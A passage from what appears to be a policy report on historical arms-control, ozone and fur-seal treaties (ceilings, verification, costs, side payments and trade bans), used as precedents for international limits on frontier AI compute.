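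START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, put a ceiling on warheads themselves. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gives the limits as 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The treaty also limited heavy missiles to 154 and their warheads to 1,540, which cut the SS-18 force in half. Each missile counted as carrying the number of warheads its owner had declared for that type, and inspectors could visit bases to check.

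Under START I, the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though the treaty let them carry 20, so 1,500 counted warheads could mean 3,000 in practice. New START counted each bomber as one warhead and, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, did not limit warheads in storage. Its ceiling of 1,550 warheads was 74 per cent below START I's, although the two treaties counted differently.

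Inspections made these later limits possible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the systems that combined satellites, declarations and inspections. Some weaker earlier systems, mostly those meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, had missed serious violations. Baker notes that the two governments accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, under a 1987 treaty, before accepting them for long-range missiles, which mattered more.

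START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The two presidents signed it in 1993, but it never entered into force. Russia abandoned it on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States formally left the ABM treaty (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). The United States wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia responded by keeping the multiple-warhead missiles that START II would have banned.

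### After New START

The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The United States and Russia met the treaty's limits by February 2018 and extended it in 2021 for the five years it allowed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine but promised to stay within the limits.

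New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no legal limit on the US and Russian arsenals has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. That period ended in August.

Each side blames the other for the failure to extend New START. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, told the state news agency in July that Washington had refused an extension because it wanted to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). He was apparently referring to the stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and got no reply. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin spokesman,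 Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" on 20 October.

Donald Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads and that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A freeze at those levels would limit China to about an eighth of either rival's stockpile, a far worse ratio than the three-fifths that divided opinion in Japan's navy in the 1920s.

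Peskov also wants the talks to cover British and French weapons. Semenov raised the same point in 1972, when he claimed the right to more Soviet submarines if America's allies built more of theirs. Smith rejected this claim.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and did not mention a treaty, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement from the preamble to START I.

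### What the ceilings cost and saved

The 1972 freeze saved the United States little on missiles, because the country had no silos under construction to cancel. The ABM treaty had a larger effect on the budget. Nixon had planned about a dozen defensive sites under the Safeguard programme. The Army finished one, in North Dakota, at a cost of about $6 billion, and stopped work on another in Montana. It shut the finished site in 1976, months after it became fully operational. The treaty spared taxpayers the cost of the remaining sites, but Congress might never have paid for them, since the Senate had let Safeguard go ahead in 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote.

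Some of the money went to weapons that the agreements did not limit. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, made his support for the 1972 agreements conditional on funds for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He also asked for money to develop a long-range submarine-launched cruise missile, which neither agreement covered.

The Soviet Union did something similar with range. The strategic agreements covered land-based missiles only if they could fly more than about 5,500 kilometres. Soviet designers built a shorter-range missile, the SS-20, from the first two stages of a three-stage ICBM, the SS-16. SALT II banned the SS-16 and its third stage but not the SS-20, and the Soviet Union deployed about 400 SS-20 launchers, with three warheads on each missile.

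American presidents also made expensive commitments at home to win support for ceilings. Carter approved a new ten-warhead ICBM, the MX, in June 1979, the month he signed SALT II, which allowed each side one new type of missile. The administration estimated that deploying 200 of them in a system of shelters would cost about $33 billion. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories while seeking Senate votes for New START. These sums bought the consent of domestic opponents, much as a side payment buys the consent of a foreign government. They should count as part of the treaties' cost, though some of the money would have gone to the same projects anyway.

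In 2020 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated what the Defense Department would pay to expand its forces if New START lapsed. Reaching the 1,700 to 2,200 warheads allowed by a 2002 treaty, by putting stored warheads back on existing missiles, would cost about $100 million at most. Reaching START II levels of 3,000 to 3,500 warheads would cost $114 billion to $172 billion, and reaching START I's 6,000 would cost $410 billion to $439 billion. Operating the larger forces would cost billions more each year. The office also noted that the United States could let the treaty lapse and change nothing, at no extra cost. New START therefore saved anywhere from nothing to more than $400 billion, depending on what the United States would have built without it.

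Nuclear forces are expensive even within the treaty ceilings. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American plans, which assumed forces of about the size New START allowed, would cost $946 billion over ten years.

The big cancellations came when the threat receded. In January 1992 George H. W. Bush ended production of the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft, stopped the MX and cancelled a new small ICBM, none of which START I required. He expected his latest round of defence cuts, which included these, to save $50 billion over five years.

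### Why the cost was acceptable

By 1972 each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so additional weapons added little to deterrence. Kissinger made a similar point in 1974 when he asked of strategic superiority, "What do you do with it?" In his 1968 report to Congress, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill 30 per cent of its people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry, and that 800 would kill 39 per cent and destroy 77 per cent. The second 400 would have killed another 22 million people, but they were unlikely to deter a Soviet leader whom the first 400 had not deterred.

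Rough parity also helped. The Soviet Union had more launchers and bigger missiles, while the United States had more warheads, more bombers and bases close to Soviet territory, so each could tell its critics that it was ahead in something. Both would have found this harder five years earlier, when the Soviet Union was still catching up and a freeze would have kept it in second place.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that belief in an unacceptable danger led states to accept nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. He cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Fear alone doesn't explain the timing of the first freeze, which came ten years after the 1962 crisis. In between, the Soviet Union reached parity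 with the United States, and both countries acquired good photographic satellites.

The 1972 agreements were also easy to leave. Both allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the Interim Agreement was due to expire after five years anyway.

### Paying to dismantle the Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range missiles stood in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. To make the cuts START I required, these states had to empty missiles of toxic fuel, blow up silos and cut up submarines. They could not readily afford this work, so the burden of compliance, which had been mainly military, became largely financial.

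US Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had already persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme spent roughly $8 billion over its first two decades, some of it to deal with chemical and biological weapons. By 2012 the Pentagon counted more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated in the former Soviet states, along with about 900 ICBMs and nearly 500 silos destroyed, 33 missile submarines dismantled and 155 bombers eliminated. "Deactivated" means that crews removed the warheads from their missiles and bombers. American inspectors did not watch Russian technicians dismantle the warheads.

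Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their warheads by the end of 1996. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million, and Ukraine also received reactor fuel in return for the uranium in its warheads. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The money and the fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014.

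In a separate deal in 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years, enough for 20,000 warheads at about 25 kilograms each. Russian plants diluted the uranium into reactor fuel, which an American company bought for use in power stations. By the last shipment in December 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion. The fuel had supplied around a tenth of American electricity for two decades.

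Because utilities paid for the fuel, the purchase cost the American treasury far less than $17 billion. Russia was also selling material that it no longer needed and had trouble guarding. Both facts made the deal unusually cheap, though American uranium miners bore some of the loss through lower prices. The deal left Russia with hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium, enough to keep or even enlarge its deployed arsenal. A surplus that the owner wants to shed is easier to buy than equipment it still uses, and AI chips are currently in use.

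### Whether the ceilings only ratified existing plans

Critics on the right attacked the 1972 freeze for locking in a Soviet lead. The Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers (1,618 for ICBMs and 740 on submarines), while the United States had 1,710. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any future treaty not leave the United States with inferior numbers, and SALT II did set equal totals.

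That didn't satisfy opponents of SALT II, who focused on the size of the missiles. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, pointed out that the Soviet Union could put ten warheads on each of its 308 heavy missiles, a type the treaty forbade the United States to build. (Brown was Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary.) The treaty allowed 820 MIRV launchers on land, which left 512 for other missiles. If all of those carried six warheads, as the Soviet SS-19 did, the Soviet land force would have had 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152 warheads. The 550 American Minuteman missiles carried 1,650.

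This arithmetic is sound but covers only land-based missiles, and most American warheads were on submarines and bombers. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States was ahead in 1972 in bombers, in weapons based near the Soviet Union and in the number of missile warheads. The article also describes the freeze as placing "only modest limits" on missiles and mattering little as arms control. Jackson's comparison also left out the trend. The United States had no plan to add silos before 1977, so the freeze limited only Soviet silo building. But the Soviet programme was already turning from new silos to better missiles, so nobody can say how many silos the freeze prevented.

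Other critics complained that the ceilings changed nothing, the view that Downs and colleagues took of the 1972 freeze. The figures that the two governments exchanged with SALT II give them some support:

| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union | SALT II ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,250 from 1981 |
| MIRV missile launchers | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |

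SALT II left both sides room to add MIRV (multiple-warhead) missiles, the weapons that worried planners most. But to meet the overall limit, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 254 launchers or bombers, while the United States could have scrapped 33 stored aircraft. In 1985 Reagan retired a Poseidon submarine with 16 working launchers to stay within the MIRV limit as a new Trident submarine entered service.

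New START looks more like a record of existing plans. The U.S. Department of State said in 2011 that the treaty's limits rested on the "rigorous analysis" of Pentagon planners. In the first data exchange that year, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below both ceilings. The United States had to cut down from 1,800 warheads and 882 missiles and bombers.

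START I is stronger evidence that states will accept costly limits. Under its counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271 in September 1990, so the ceiling of 6,000 required both to cut by more than 40 per cent. Russia's economic collapse would have shrunk its arsenal even without a treaty, but the United States faced no such pressure and still destroyed missiles and bombers that it could have kept.

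Defenders of the ceilings also argue that a limit is worth having even when it is close to existing plans, because each side's plans depend on what it expects from the other. A planner who knows the rival will have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads doesn't have to prepare for 3,000. The expiry of New START will eventually test this, because neither arsenal should grow much without the treaty if it only recorded what both governments wanted. The Congressional Budget Office expected a large American expansion to take decades, but either side could load stored warheads onto existing missiles far sooner, and inspectors no longer visit the bases to count the deployed warheads.

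## Case history: the ozone treaty's production freezes since 1987

Of the three treaties, only the Montreal Protocol is still in force. Its members began with a freeze in 1989, agreed a year later to end CFC production, and in 2016 extended the treaty to chemicals that do not harm ozone. Every UN member state has joined.

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, blow plastic foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it committed them only to research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone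 over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and 45 states and the European Economic Community had signed it by the deadline a year later.

### The limits of 1987

The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It first needed at least eleven ratifications from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so no producer had to make cuts while most of the others stayed out.

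Each member that made CFCs had to limit both its production and its consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a tonne counts when it reaches the national market, even if it then sits in a warehouse. Both limits applied to the combined total of five CFCs, each weighted by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), and were set relative to the member's own 1986 figures.

Suppose a country made 100 kilotonnes of CFC-11 and 50 kilotonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, and neither imported nor exported any. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1.0 and CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8, so the country's baseline is:

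(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted kilotonnes

The schedule in the UK Treaty Series text then gives these limits, in weighted kilotonnes a year:

| From | Share of 1986 level | Consumption limit | Extra production allowed | Production limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 140 | 14 (10% of 1986) | 154 |
| July 1993 | 80% | 112 | 14 (10% of 1986) | 126 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 70 | 21 (15% of 1986) | 91 |

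A producer could use the extra allowance only to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries or to take over output from a plant in another member state. The allowance was a share of 1986 production and did not shrink with the main limit, so by the last step it would have made up nearly a quarter of what a country could produce.

Weighting let each country choose which chemicals to cut. To reduce its weighted total from 140 to 112 kilotonnes, the country could stop making 28 kilotonnes of CFC-11, 35 kilotonnes of CFC-113, or some mixture. Firms could start where CFCs were easiest to replace, such as in aerosol sprays, for which they already had substitutes in 1987. Similar weights would close the loophole that a simple count of AI accelerators would leave in a compute cap.

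Halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, were counted separately from CFCs, so a member could not offset more halon by cutting CFCs. Their ozone depletion potentials ranged from 3 to 10. The 1987 text froze halons at 1986 levels from January 1992 and scheduled no cuts after that.

Unusually, the deepest cut, of 50 per cent, would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Its supporters therefore did not need to win another vote.

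### Clauses that lowered the cost

Article 2.6 let a member add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987, had provided for them in national legislation before 1987, and completed them by the end of 1990. The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. But the added output could not take a country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms a head, or about 140 kilotonnes for the Soviet Union's 280 million people. The missile freeze of 1972 had made a similar exception for silos under construction, and the naval treaty of 1922 for a few battleships that were almost finished. All three exceptions reduced how much past spending the limits wasted.

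Members could also transfer production quotas to each other, which the Protocol called "industrial rationalization". If two countries that each made 20 kilotonnes in 1986 had to halve their output, one could transfer its quota of 10 to the other and close its plant, while the other kept producing 20. Total production would be the same, but they would avoid the expense of running two plants half empty. In 1987 only members that had produced less than 25 kilotonnes could take part, but the members later dropped that condition. The European Economic Community got a related concession that let its member states meet their consumption limits jointly.

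Article 5 let developing countries delay compliance by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay. A country of 50 million people that used 0.1 kilograms per person could therefore almost triple its annual consumption, from 5 kilotonnes to just under 15, before any freeze applied.

The baseline for developing countries was also more generous. It was their average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms a head, whichever was lower. Industrial countries' baseline year, 1986, had already passed when they met in 1987, but a developing country could still raise its baseline by using more CFCs through 1997. The rule therefore rewarded growth in the consumption that the treaty aimed to reduce.

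The clause that most shaped the treaty's later history let members tighten the limits without writing a new treaty. Panels of experts had to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, starting in 1990. Based on these reviews, members could change the chemicals' ozone depletion potentials (ODPs) or the schedule of limits. They had to try for consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of the members voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision bound all members six months after notification, including those who had voted against it.

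This procedure, called an adjustment, works only for chemicals already in the treaty. New chemicals need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The members seem never to have needed the vote. In July 2026 two eastern European countries were competing for one committee seat. According to the official record from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, a ballot would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history.

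### Closing the market to outsiders

Article 4 restricted trade with non-members in stages. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members. By 1992 they had to list products containing these chemicals and, within a year of the list taking effect, stop importing those products from non-members. The list they adopted covers refrigerators, air conditioners for cars and buildings, most aerosols, insulation panels and portable fire extinguishers. A country that exported refrigerators could therefore lose its foreign customers by staying out of the treaty, even if it never exported any CFCs.

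The members also had to decide whether to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They concluded in 1993 that a ban was not feasible, because the solvent evaporates during manufacture and customs officers have nothing to test for.

Exports to non-members also became less attractive, because from January 1993 they no longer counted as a deduction from consumption. After July 1993, the country in the example has a consumption limit of 112 kilotonnes. If it makes 112 and sells 20 to another member, its consumption is 92 and it can import 20 more. If it sells the 20 to a non-member, its consumption stays at 112 and it can import nothing. The 1987 text banned exports to non-members only for developing countries. The ban covers every member in the consolidated version published by the Centre for International Law in Singapore, *1987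 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes changes made up to 2018.

Two further rules made it harder for states to choose which parts of the treaty to accept. States cannot join with reservations, and under the later amendments, a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. A state outside the treaty is exempt from the trade bans only if the members find that it fully complies with the limits and has supplied the data to prove it.

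Trade bans matter because they make it costlier to stay out of a treaty as more states join. The ozone treaty's bans did not need to be applied for long against any large country, and most of the important producers had already joined by the time the ban on products took effect in 1993.

### London, 1990: a phase-out and a fund

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and had not joined by the end of 1989. Both used very little CFC per person and planned to make many more refrigerators. The ten-year delay the Protocol offered developing countries was of little use to them, because they had no limits outside the treaty. The Protocol also promised subsidies and credits but did not specify an amount or create a body to pay them.

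If China and India had stayed out of the treaty, they could have undone much of the other countries' work. At 0.3 kilograms a head, the level the treaty allowed a developing country, their nearly two billion people would have consumed almost 600 kilotonnes a year, compared with world consumption of roughly 1,000 kilotonnes in 1986. In the opening section's inequality, the industrial countries had a large H that depended on what China and India decided. For China and India, H and P were small compared with C, but the industrial countries could change that balance by raising S.

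The members met in London in June 1990 and changed the treaty in both of the available ways. By adjustment, they turned the 50 per cent cut in the original CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and set the same end date for most uses of halons. By amendment, they added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen two years later they brought the main dates forward again, to the start of 1994 for halons and the start of 1996 for CFCs, with exemptions for uses that they agreed were essential. A country that had accepted a freeze and a half cut in 1987 therefore had to give up nearly all its consumption within nine years, as the table shows:

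| Decision | CFC limit for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% of 1986 level from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% of 1986 level from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, but it now applied to the London schedule, so their freeze began in July 1999 and they had to phase out CFCs by 2010.

In return, the London amendment set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations, and it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of complying. Seven industrial and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's executive committee.

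The amendment also added Article 5.5, under which developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because the help fell short. The other members must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and they cannot start violation proceedings against that country until they have done so.

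Finally, the members changed the voting rule for adjustments. The old rule counted consumption, which gave rich countries most of the weight. The new one requires two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a tighter schedule on the other.

The treaty's members budgeted $160 million for the Multilateral Fund's first three years, 1991 to 1993, and promised up to $80 million more if other large countries, meaning China and India, joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. This explains why the fund's budget table lists $160 million for that period, while the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives an initial sum of $240 million.

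China and India refused the version of the treaty without a fund and accepted the version with one, which suggests that the money mattered. But the import ban on CFCs had begun in 1990 and the ban on products was approaching, so the trade penalties for staying out were growing at the same time. The change in voting rights may also have helped. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992 and never drew on the Fund, so the trade measures are the more likely reason it joined. For China and India, the record isn't enough to tell the effect of the money from that of the trade measures.

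### What the Fund has paid

The Fund began by paying for projects at individual factories and later paid for whole industries to close on a timetable. In 1999, for example, it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million over about a decade to shut down CFC production, paid in instalments as each country met its yearly targets. China closed five of its last six CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

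The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that by December 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and that countries had completed 87 per cent of the projects. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a slightly higher total of $4.49 billion approved to 2025, with $5.14 billion pledged and $3.90 billion paid out. Of the approved money that it assigns to groups of countries, more than 90 per cent went to the larger consumers.

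The members refill the Fund every three years. Some of each budget is new money, and the rest is money left from earlier periods, plus interest:

| Period | New contributions | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | $455 million | $510 million |
| 2003–05 | $474 million | $573 million |
| 2012–14 | $400 million | $450 million |
| 2021–23 | $475 million | $540 million |
| 2024–26 | $526 million | $965 million |
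| 2027–29 | $360 million | $695 million |

The members agreed on the figures in the last row in Kigali, Rwanda, on 7 November 2026. The new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. The experts had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

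The Ozone Secretariat described the package as "continued and adequate support", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates thought it did not match countries' real needs. Besides the cost of obeying the limits, the estimate covered more efficient equipment, air monitoring and digital tools for repair technicians, so countries could still meet their limits with a smaller budget. But a developing country that misses one now has a stronger case for blaming the shortfall, as Article 5 allows.

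### The freeze on HFCs

The treaty's next freeze applied to some of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. Industry had moved from CFCs first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But many HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to phase HFCs down.

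The amendment measures HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and divides the world into four groups:

| Group | HFC years in the baseline | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
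| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% | Freeze from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | 65% | Freeze from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

Only developing countries got a freeze. Industrial countries had to start with a cut, and their limit has been 60 per cent of the baseline since 2024 (65 per cent since 2025 for Russia's group). The first group of developing countries makes its first cut, of 10 per cent, in 2029, and the second group does so in 2032.

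The addition for HCFCs makes these freezes looser than they sound. Suppose a developing country used HFCs worth 100 units of warming a year in 2020 to 2022 and had an HCFC baseline worth 80. Its HFC limit is 100 plus 65 per cent of 80, or 152, so it can increase its HFC use by about half under the "freeze". The negotiators included the addition because countries were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs and would need more HFCs. But a limit so far above current use costs countries little at first, and the amendment will be tested only when the later cuts begin to restrict use.

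By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and the Ozone Secretariat reported that almost all of them had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Fund had approved plans for 91 developing countries, worth $174.5 million in all.

In developing countries the fall began in 2023, just after the baseline years ended and a year before their main freeze. Stockpiling could explain this, because the treaty counts purchases rather than use, so firms could raise the baseline by buying extra in 2020 to 2022 and then buy less. A real move to other refrigerants could also explain it, and a single year's fall is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

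The group with the latest dates has baseline years that end in December 2026 and a freeze that begins in 2028. Its countries have therefore had three years in which extra consumption raised their future limit. Iran, which is in this group, has still not ratified the amendment. An Iranian official told the November meeting that American and Israeli attacks on the country had delayed ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. Iran has no urgent commercial reason to ratify, because the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified does not begin until 2033.

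### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Members had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have shrunk each year as the stock ran down.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported from air samples at remote stations that CFC-11 emissions had risen. Ultraviolet light destroys about 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so scientists can estimate new emissions from how fast the concentration falls. It had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and CFC-11 was arriving in Hawaii together with other industrial pollutants.

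The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Its more detailed models showed that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal chemical, an HCFC whose supply China was reducing under the same treaty. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions. Nobody has firmly identified the source of the rest.

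Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. Two studies reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. The violation had lasted around six years and ended within about two years of its discovery.

The members imposed no penalty on China. Their decisions in 2018 and 2019 asked for more scientific work and for stronger monitoring and enforcement. They had been stricter with Russia, which told them in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They restricted Russian exports of CFCs, and a group of donors paid to close the plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Exposure may have been enough in China's case because its government had reported compliance and taken the Fund's money to close its CFC industry, so it had a reputation and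 future payments to protect.

The discovery also depended on CFC-11 having no natural source and staying in the air for about half a century, which let scientists detect illegal production without entering the country responsible. A hidden stock of AI chips leaves no such trace, so parties to a compute cap would have to find it by other means.

Even for gases, the method works only within range of a monitoring station, and large parts of the world, particularly in the global South, have none close enough to locate a source. At the November 2026 meeting, the members discussed adding stations but could not agree, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of the data.

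The members also had to consider a new discrepancy involving HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making a common HCFC and one of the most powerful greenhouse gases under the treaty. Since 2020 the Kigali amendment has required factories to destroy it as far as practicable, but the Ozone Secretariat says the amount in the atmosphere still does not match what countries report. In response, the members encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for another report.

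## Freezes that were paid for, broke down or were never agreed

Governments signed the naval, missile and ozone treaties and mostly kept to them for years, so finding out which features of those treaties mattered also requires cases that went differently. In 1911 the owners of the North Pacific's fur seals paid other states to stop hunting them. Limits on North Korean reactors, tin exports and whaling broke down, wholly or in part. A ban on making nuclear material for weapons has been on the diplomatic agenda since the 1990s, but no one has negotiated a text. Not all of these are strictly freezes, since the sealing and whaling agreements banned hunting and the tin agreement capped exports, but each called for states to give up something valuable.

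### Fur seals, 1911

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend the rest of the year in the open ocean. Their main breeding grounds are the Pribilofs in the Bering Sea, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. On the islands, workers could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because each bull mates with many females. Hunters at sea shot whatever they could reach. Many of these seals were pregnant females, and others sank or escaped wounded, according to NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* counts three deaths for each nursing mother shot, because her unborn pup died with her and her pup on the beach starved.

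Two attempts to control seal hunting at sea had already failed. In 1893 arbitrators in Paris rejected an American claim to control the Bering Sea and drew up their own rules for British and American sealers. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* reports that hunting at sea then increased. The rules did not bind Japanese sealers, who came to dominate the industry, according to Canadiana. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan signed a convention that needed the agreement of Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations. Britain refused, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

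In July 1911 all four states signed a new convention that banned hunting at sea north of 30 degrees north, except for traditional hunting by indigenous people in canoes. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (University of Oregon) compensated the states that gave up hunting at sea with skins taken on land. The United States and Russia each had to give 15 per cent of their yearly skins to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a smaller herd, owed 10 per cent each to the United States, Canada and Russia. Each owner of a herd therefore kept 70 per cent of its skins.

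The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, but it could recover the money by keeping skins from their shares. In years when it allowed no commercial killing, it owed each of them $10,000, also recoverable in skins, with 4 per cent interest. This cost the American treasury little beyond the skins, and it gave Canada and Japan a reason to want a bigger herd. Canada and Japan would each receive 1,500 skins in a year when the United States took 10,000, and 9,000 if a larger herd allowed it to take 60,000.

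Any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea outside another member's territorial waters. Members also closed their ports to sealers and banned the sale of skins from the protected herds unless the skins carried an official mark. Britain was a member, so the ban covered London, whose prices the convention used to value the skins. A fleet from a non-member state would therefore have struggled to sell its catch.

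The Pribilof herd had shrunk to about 216,000 animals by 1912. It then grew by about 8.6 per cent a year until 1924, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Northern Fur Seal (Callorhinus ursinus)* (2022). NOAA Fisheries puts the later peak at about 2.2 million, in the 1940s and early 1950s, though its *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) gives 1.5 million. The peak was therefore about seven to ten times the 1912 level. Both the convention and Congress's five-year ban on sealing on the islands, which began in 1912, contributed to the recovery.

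The payments may have mattered less to Canada than they seem to. KnowBC, a reference work on British Columbia, reports that the Canadian and American sealing fleet fell from 124 vessels in 1892 to four in 1911. By then Canada had little left to give up, so C in the opening section's inequality had fallen, and the herd was close to collapse, so H had risen. Japan's case is better evidence that payments worked, because its sealers were still active.

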